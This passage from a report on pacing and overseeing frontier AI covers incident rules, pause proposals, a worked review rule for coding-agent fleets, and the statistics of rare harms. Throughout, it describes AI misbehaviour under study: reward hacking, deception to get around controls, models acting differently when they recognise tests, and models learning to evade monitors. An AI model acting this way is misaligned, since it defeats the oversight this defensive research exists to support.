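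The FDA first proposed such plans in 2019, using the example of software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without losing sensitivity. If the protocol required the software to detect at least 95 per cent of real emergencies on a reserved set of patient records, a new version that detected 96 per cent and halved the false alarms could go into use without another review. A version that detected only 93 per cent could not, however few false alarms it gave. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer also finds that the software can predict instability 15 minutes ahead. The plan did not cover this claim, so the manufacturer needs a new review before making it.

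The plan specifies the permitted change and the test before anyone sees the new version. This is possible because the device has one stated purpose and hospital records show which patients became unstable. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and developers often lack correct answers to test it against. The method would be easier to apply to a single safeguard, including one that updates automatically, than to a whole model.

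Other public rules specify when a company must report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of large frontier models 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027. These deadlines leave the response to the company. Because they run from discovery, they also do not speed up detection, and a company with poor monitoring gets more time in practice. If an agent escapes its controls on 1 March and the company discovers this on 11 March, California may not hear of it until 26 March and New York until 14 March.

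The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California's definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. GPT-6.1 Astra's deception would not have counted as an incident if OpenAI's researchers provoked it in such a test.

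### Thresholds against discretion

Supporters of fixed thresholds want companies to commit to them in advance, because companies' judgement is least reliable when a valuable product is waiting for release. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises schemes that let a company proceed once it has convinced auditors that a model is safe. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the verdict would rest on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to continue. A numerical threshold also lets rivals and governments check whether a company has kept its word.

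Opponents reply that a number can be precise without measuring danger. Perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, and the 2025 framework's capability thresholds did not cover the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. A company with full discretion can respond to problems that no one listed in advance. Westover concedes much of this. Ideally, he writes, a competent team would decide at every moment which research to allow, but he does not think that companies could agree on such an arrangement or that legislators could write it down. Another objection to full discretion is that it also lets a company decide not to stop.

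Thresholds based on danger may also trigger too late. Westover compares them to a plan to brake only near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Suppose a capability score rises by 5 points a month, the company evaluates its models every three months, and new safeguards take two months to build. The score could rise 25 points before the safeguards are ready, so the threshold must be at least that far below the dangerous level. If the score began to rise seven times as fast, the same speedup seen in the fall of OpenAI's pretraining loss, the margin would have to be 175 points.

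Westover therefore prefers limits that apply now, regardless of the latest evaluation results. One of his options is to bar any model less than six months old from AI research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of each company's computing power that goes to improving capabilities, and having independent auditors verify how the company uses its computing power. In their illustrative company, that share starts at 64 per cent. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. Some of the measurements already exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its computing power, what share of its research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents.

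Such limits can be set without measuring danger, but they restrict companies even when the danger is small, and they could slow the wrong ones. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) supports developing workable pacing methods now because policymakers will otherwise adopt a flawed one later, but he says nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice.

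Several of the proposals mix the two approaches, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. For example, Amodei's legislative proposal would let an agency lengthen the 60-to-90-day wait. An agency that can only make a rule stricter can protect against surprises without giving companies a way around the rule, but if it is overcautious, it could still delay useful models for a long time.

### Planning for an emergency

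Developers have weeks to decide how to respond when a model crosses a threshold in a test, but may have only hours when a model is already causing harm. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts incident response from computer security to this second case. Developers would prepare, monitor the deployed model, carry out a correction, and repair the cause before restoring service. The corrections range from blocking particular users or limiting how often they can send requests, to disabling a feature, to shutting the model down. A company that has built and rehearsed the milder options is less likely to have to choose between doing nothing and cutting off every customer.

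Returning to an earlier model requires similar preparation. The old version must be available, its safeguards must work, and customers' software must accept it. The "bumpers" proposal from Anthropic researchers also depends on being able to go back and retrain when an audit finds signs of misalignment.

One company's shutdown does not help if its rivals' models have the same fault. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), propose that when a model fails an agreed set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause certain work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would resume only after analysing the capability and meeting agreed safety thresholds. A false alarm could therefore interrupt work across the industry. If ten developers each ran one independent test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, there would be about a 40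 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The developers would need to confirm failures quickly or require stronger evidence for a joint pause than for pausing their own work.

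## Designing a rule for AI safety responses, and its limits

A developer that prepares emergency measures in advance must still decide what evidence should trigger them and what should end them. Several proposals would use ideas from control engineering to make these decisions, but they leave much of the adaptation rule for the developer to specify.

### Three proposals

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier says that practitioners who prefer to learn by trial and error still need "principled frameworks for when and how to adapt, rather than purely ad-hoc responses".

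Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from the computer hardware through the training process and the model's behaviour up to society. Each layer has its own measurements and means of intervention, and a change in one affects the others. For example, badly chosen training data can undermine the filters on a model's output.

A worked example connects the training layer to the behaviour layer. Let w be the model's weights, u the change that training makes to them, and y a safety score such as toxicity:

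new w = w − u + noise

y = c·w + noise

If c is known, standard methods can estimate w from the score and calculate the best change. With a single weight and c = 2, a developer would correct a score 0.6 above target by lowering the weight by 0.3, ignoring noise and the penalty for the change. Perrier calls this a toy model. A real score depends on billions of weights, and nobody can write down the relationship. The stack shows developers where they could measure and intervene, but it doesn't include a threshold for intervening, an error rate or a limit on the size of a change.

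Another proposal applies feedback control to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Developers could pause after each round of self-improvement, test the new system and correct any drift in its values. Much early writing on AI safety instead assumed that developers would have to give the first self-improving system exactly the right values, because any error might grow. Supporters of feedback control compare this to reaching Mars by aiming a rocket perfectly at launch. An error of a hundredth of a degree would make the rocket miss by nearly 40,000 kilometres after travelling 225 million kilometres in a straight line, but a spacecraft that measures its course and fires its thrusters can correct much larger errors.

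This requires tests that cover the main ways values could drift, corrections that reliably reduce each kind of drift, and a definition of the target. The proposal lists these requirements but does not meet them. Critics object that a controller's performance is limited by the quality of its measurements, and that nobody can yet measure how far a model is from being aligned. They also doubt that corrections designed for small drifts would work if one round suddenly made the system more capable.

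Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* comes closest to a usable procedure. The name refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter, and the procedure is meant for AI systems of roughly human-expert ability:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model and audit it at several points, using many methods in parallel.
2. If they find a warning sign, they look for its cause, for example by reading training logs or testing versions saved earlier in training.
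3. They rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change what seems to have caused the problem, and train again.
4. They repeat this until the warning signs stop. If the same failures keep recurring, they change plans.
5. They continue monitoring after release and return to step 2 if they see a substantial warning sign.

Anthropic had already done something similar on a small scale. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 and found reward hacking on coding tasks, where the model exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Adjusting the fine-tuning partly fixed this.

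Under the procedure, a warning sign also warrants a reaction if it leads well-informed experts to believe that the model is less aligned than they expected, or that it has a non-negligible chance of being severely misaligned. This test lets developers use evidence that no statistic covers. But two groups of experts could read the same audit differently, and the essay gives no figure for a non-negligible chance. According to the essay, the judgement is also likely to depend partly on competitors and regulators, since a company can investigate more risks if its rivals are not taking much greater ones.

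### A rule for a fleet of coding agents

The following rule is this report's own illustration, not any company's practice. Suppose a company's coding agents together take 100,000 actions a day, such as editing a file or running a program. A filter normally flags 1 action in 1,000, mostly by mistake. Reviewers also examine 200 randomly chosen actions a day and record a violation whenever an agent did something its instructions forbade.

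The company applies the CUSUM test described earlier to the flags, with a threshold of 11.5. If the flag rate triples, the alarm comes after about 8,900 actions, or just over two hours. If flags are independent, a false alarm occurs about once every four years. After an alarm, agents need approval before they change shared code, and reviewers examine 1,000 random actions a day instead of 200.

A threshold of 4.2 would cut the detection delay to 46 minutes, but it would cause a false alarm about once a day. Since each alarm leads to at least three days of tight review, the fleet would spend about three quarters of its time under it. Clustered flags could cause similarly excessive review even at the higher threshold, so the company should count each burst as one flag.

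Review also tightens at once after a single severe event from a list the company wrote beforehand, such as an agent deleting customers' data. The reasons for this are statistical as well as practical. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares how strongly test results favour one harm rate over another half as large. If the rates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, a clean record on 520 tests changes the odds by only 0.3 per cent, while one harmful result nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, one harmful result in 520 tests favours the lower rate about sevenfold, because the higher rate would usually have produced about five harmful results.

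The company relaxes review only after reviewers have examined about 3,000 randomly chosen actions in a row without finding a violation. If the true violation rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The company can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses the same calculation to decide when an agent may act without approval. It shows that a rule of thumb of ten clean approvals cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9 per cent.

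The company has to count violations for this purpose and ignore flags. Even a well-behaved fleet triggers a flag on 1 action in 1,000, so it would have only a 5 per cent chance of going 3,000 actions without a flag.

Any violation restarts the count. If the true violation rate is 1 in 10,000, reviewers will need to examine about 3,500 actions on average before the company relaxes review, and if it is 1 in 1,000, about 19,000. With unlimited restarts, even an unsafe fleet would eventually pass by luck, so the rule allows only two attempts. A fleet with a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 then has about a 10 per cent chance of passing, which the company could reduce to 5 per cent by requiring 3,700 clean actions in each attempt.

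Taneja and Weber point out a more serious weakness. If reviewers reject an agent's bad proposals, the remaining record is clean because of the reviewers and provides little evidence of what the agent would do without them. The company can reduce this problem by scoring each proposal before anyone corrects it. Agents might still behave differently when they know they need approval, so the company should relax review for a tenth of the fleet first. Taneja and Weber know of no way to tell from the record alone how agents would behave without review.

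The 200 daily reviews continue however good the record becomes. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a training experiment in which one AI model checked another's work. Once correct work became common, the checking model had too little incentive to inspect it. At one point it abstained 99.7 per cent of the time, and undetected failures then dominated.

If both attempts to relax review fail, the company returns to an earlier model and retrains. The new model must pass an acceptance test before it replaces the old one. It must do the ordinary work at least as well, avoid the recorded violations when testers replay those tasks, and complete 3,000 fresh tasks without a violation. OpenAI used similar replays to test new safeguards for a long-running model, rerunning a small set of cases in which the model had pursued misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably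 more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity.

A model that passes starts on a tenth of the fleet, under tight review. The agents then take 10,000 actions a day, so the CUSUM test needs 21 hours to detect a tripled rate, but they still take only about 8,900 actions in that time. The company also has to remeasure the normal flag rate. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, warn that a monitor calibrated to one model can become unreliable as soon as a company installs the next.

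| Part | Tightening review | Relaxing review | Replacing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal to watch | Flags and severe events | Violations in random samples | Failed attempts to relax review |
| Trigger | CUSUM total of 11.5, or one severe event | About 3,000 clean actions in a row | Two failed attempts |
| Guarantee | A false alarm about every four years, if flags are independent | Violation rate below 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence for one attempt | The same bound on the test tasks |
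| Size of the change | Approval for shared code, 1,000 reviews a day | Normal review for a tenth of the fleet, then the rest | An earlier model until a retrained one passes |
| Test | The count of clean actions | Continued CUSUM and 200 reviews a day | Acceptance test, then a tenth of the fleet |

### Harms too rare to count

A violation rate just below 1 in 1,000 would still mean nearly 100 violations a day. That may be tolerable for untidy edits to files, but not for anything severe. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a severe harm occurs in fewer than one in a million actions, the company needs about 3 million actions without one. The fleet produces that many in a month, but reviewing them at 1,000 a day would take more than eight years. An automatic monitor could check them all, but if it missed half of all severe harms, the company would need 6 million actions with none detected.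 It is also hard to measure how often a monitor misses harms that have never occurred.

Even a one-in-a-million rate would allow about 36 severe harms a year at this volume. Taneja and Weber stress that limiting the risk per action does not limit the risk over a period. Keeping the chance of any severe harm in a year below 10 per cent would require a rate below about 1 in 350 million. The fleet would need 28 years to show this with clean actions alone.

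Some harms require several steps, which developers can test separately. Suppose an agent must complete four steps to cause the harm, and testers start it at the beginning of each. By a formula derived in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), 24 clean tests at each step, or 96 in total, are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of the agent completing all four steps without failing at any is below one in a million.

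That figure is for an agent that gets only one try at each step. If it can make 1,000 attempts and every failure sends it back to the beginning, the total rises to 532 tests. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the total is about 43,000, because it can retry each step until it succeeds.

These savings assume that the agent's chance of success at any step in deployment never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. The tests do not check this assumption, and a hidden common cause could make it false. Suppose that on 1 task in 1,000 something makes the agent pursue the harmful goal, and it then succeeds at all four steps. Separate tests would show a success rate of 1 in 1,000 at each step and suggest a combined risk of one in a trillion, but the true risk would be 1 in 1,000.

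Importance sampling, introduced earlier for comparing policies, can also reduce the number of trials needed. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses it to estimate how often a model would produce a specified failure on a fixed prompt. This helps when developers can already describe the failure, but they still have to find the relevant prompts.

Kaur instead suggests using tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. Suppose a team of skilled testers could provoke harm from 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the team tested a model and failed to provoke harm, the odds that the model is unsafe would fall to one ninth of what they were. Suppose also that ordinary test prompts drew harm from an unsafe model once in 1,000 tries and from a safe one once in 2,000. It would then take about 4,400 clean results from those prompts to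 provide as much evidence. Kaur's figures are illustrative, and a developer can estimate the real rates only by trying the same tests on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

### Models that recognise tests

Counting clean results works only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Suppose a model recognises 99.9 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Only about three of 3,000 clean tests would be informative, and three clean results cannot rule out a violation rate of 63 per cent.

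Experimental evidence suggests that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, while adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another study in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models.

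Evaluators can discard the tests a model recognises, but this shrinks samples that are often already small. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 320 audits per model, 20 in each of 16 scenarios, and the evaluators dropped those in which a judge detected awareness of the test. Even 20 clean audits in a scenario could not rule out a violation rate of 13.9 per cent there. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Adding more tests may not help because, as Kaur notes, if a model adopts one strategy whenever it suspects a test, all the results depend on that strategy.

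The best reply so far is to build tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next response. The model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. For misbehaviours whose frequency later changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 84 per cent of the time.

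Its estimates of the actual rates were usually within a factor of two to five. But for GPT-5.4 it performed no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same, and it underestimated one kind of misbehaviour 21-fold. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Such differences would be a particular problem for coding agents, which depend on files and programs that change as they work. The smallest rate the study set out to detect was about 1 in 33,000, so replays of this size would not settle the one-in-a-million question either.

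For some risks, a realistic test may be impossible. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that some dangerous behaviour could occur only in high-stakes work that companies probably do not yet give to AI models. A model offered such work could reasonably suspect that it was being tested.

The acceptance test is more exposed to this problem than the fleet rule's daily operation, because in daily operation reviewers sample real work. This is another reason to start a new model on a tenth of the fleet.

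### Retraining until the alarms stop

If developers keep retraining until no detector raises an alarm, they may end up with a model that the detectors cannot catch. *Putting up Bumpers* acknowledges this selection pressure and gives rough estimates of how much is tolerable. With excellent versions of all the detectors it lists, developers could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without making the detectors much less effective, but with only two or three detectors and bad luck, a handful of rounds could lead to failure.

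A simple calculation shows why the number of detectors matters so much. Let q be the chance that a round of training produces a dangerously misaligned model, and m the chance that all the detectors miss such a model. If they never raise false alarms, the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is

q·m / (q·m + 1 − q).

The table assumes that each detector misses 10 per cent of misaligned models, independently of the others. Two detectors together then miss 1 misaligned model in 100, and six miss 1 in a million.

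| Average rounds needed to produce an aligned model | Chance that the accepted model is misaligned, two detectors | The same, six detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 8% | 0.0009% |
| 100 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0.1% |

A long series of failures therefore suggests that training seldom produces an aligned model, so a pass is more likely to be a mistake.

The six-detector column is probably too optimistic, because the detectors may share blind spots and retraining may make each one less accurate. If retraining raised each detector's miss rate to 50 per cent, all six together would miss 1 misaligned model in 64. With an average of ten rounds, the risk would be 12 per cent instead of 0.0009 per cent.

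*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a small language model could learn to evade even accurate monitors that penalised it during training. A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked, and monitors with unrelated errors were more robust. Frequent or heavy penalties suppressed more cheating but were more likely to teach the model to evade monitors. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* similarly argues that training on human ratings can favour the faults that people overlook.

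Unlike this kind of training, which penalises the model whenever a detector reacts, Anthropic's loop has developers find and remove the cause of a warning sign, such as a badly designed reward. This should put less pressure on the detectors, but some remains because developers still keep the first model that passes. Anthropic therefore suggests adding new detectors late in a long series of attempts. If a model clearly misbehaves in a planted test but a method that examines its internal workings finds nothing wrong, developers should doubt the whole set of detectors before they retrain again.

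The fleet rule could limit the pressure by allowing, say, three rounds of retraining before the company has to change its approach. It could also reserve one detector for the final decision and keep its results from the people who design the training. This protection would weaken each time the reserved detector rejected a model and the company tried again.

Damage to a detector may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that after earlier training had obscured a model's deceptive reasoning, further training made that reasoning easier for a monitor to catch. The researchers had deliberately taught the model to deceive, so it is unclear how well the remedy would work on deception that arose unintentionally.

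### Responses that arrive too late

A correct decision may be useless if it takes effect too late. Carlucci and colleagues studied this problem by applying methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries to a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. In one of their scenarios, the staff rightly decide to shut an agent down, but the agent does the damage before the command reaches it. The delay might come from an approval procedure or a warning that sits in a queue.

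They used a figure from public documents of about 30 minutes between detection and human review. The fleet in the illustration takes about 2,100 actions in that time. If the company then needed a three-hour meeting before it could tighten review, the total delay after a tripling of the flag rate would be more than five and a half hours, or about 23,000 actions. Removing the meeting would save more time than lowering the CUSUM threshold to 4.2, which would save less than an hour and a half and cause daily false alarms.

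The fleet rule therefore tightens review automatically and leaves people to decide afterwards whether the alarm was justified. This is acceptable because a false alarm only slows work for a few days. Similarly, OpenAI's monitor for long-running sessions can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

An alarm comes too late when a single action does irreversible harm, so such actions need approval beforehand, even when the agent has a perfect record. Taneja and Weber permanently exclude 13 kinds of action from unattended use, including destructive commands and changes to access rights, because these actions remain irreversible however clean the agent's record is.

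Retraining is easier to protect from the effects of delay because a company can usually pause between rounds of AI development for as long as its tests take. A rocket, as supporters of feedback control point out, keeps moving while engineers think. Pausing is much harder when customers rely on a deployed system or when competitors continue.

Human review can also be too slow to end a response. According to the documents that Carlucci and colleagues collected, reviewers at Anthropic read roughly 30 monitoring summaries a week. At that pace, reading 3,000 would take nearly two years. A company using a rule like this one has to pay for enough reviewers or accept a weaker bound.

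Safeguards can also loosen slowly without anyone deciding to relax them. In another scenario, staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and add no reviewers as the agents' output grows. Each step seems reasonable, but the same pressure for productivity weakens every layer at once, so the layers no longer make up for each other's failures. Carlucci and colleagues also found that published company frameworks name someone who can expand a model's deployment early but nobody who can restrict it. A written rule can name someone to restrict deployment and set an expiry date for every exception.

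The analysis shows how such failures could happen, but not how often they do. It is based on public documents, so some responsibilities that appear to be missing may exist inside companies that have not published them.

### A plant without a reliable model

Most guarantees in control engineering depend on a model of the plant, or at least on a limit on the model's error. Researchers can describe AI systems in the same terms. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), for example, treats a language model as the plant and a second model, trained to imitate human preferences, as the source of feedback. But describing an AI system this way does not supply the guarantees, and *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) leaves to future work the conditions under which an AI agent stays stable while it adapts or switches between controllers.

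Perrier replies that engineers developed robust and stochastic control for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can provide useful limits on risk. Approximate models can do this when engineers can bound their error. The rule for safe controller changes described earlier allowed no change when the model error was as large as the permitted loss of stability margin. Nobody has a comparable error bound for a language model, so a developer who applied the rule strictly could never retrain the model, and one who guessed the bound would have no guarantee that retraining was safe.

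Some parts of an adaptation rule need no model of the plant. The CUSUM test needs only the normal flag rate and the rate it should detect, and the count of clean actions needs only a random sample and competent reviewers. The test can show a company that its agents' behaviour has changed, and the count can show that violations are probably rare, but neither can predict what retraining will do.

Simple feedback, such as a thermostat's, often works without an accurate model of the plant, but only if the designer knows which way a correction pushes the plant. In retraining, as with the shower lever of unknown sign, that direction can be unclear. A penalty that halves the number of alarms may have halved the misbehaviour, or it may have taught the AI model to misbehave in places the monitor does not cover. To find out which has happened, the company needs a separate measurement that was not used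 in training.
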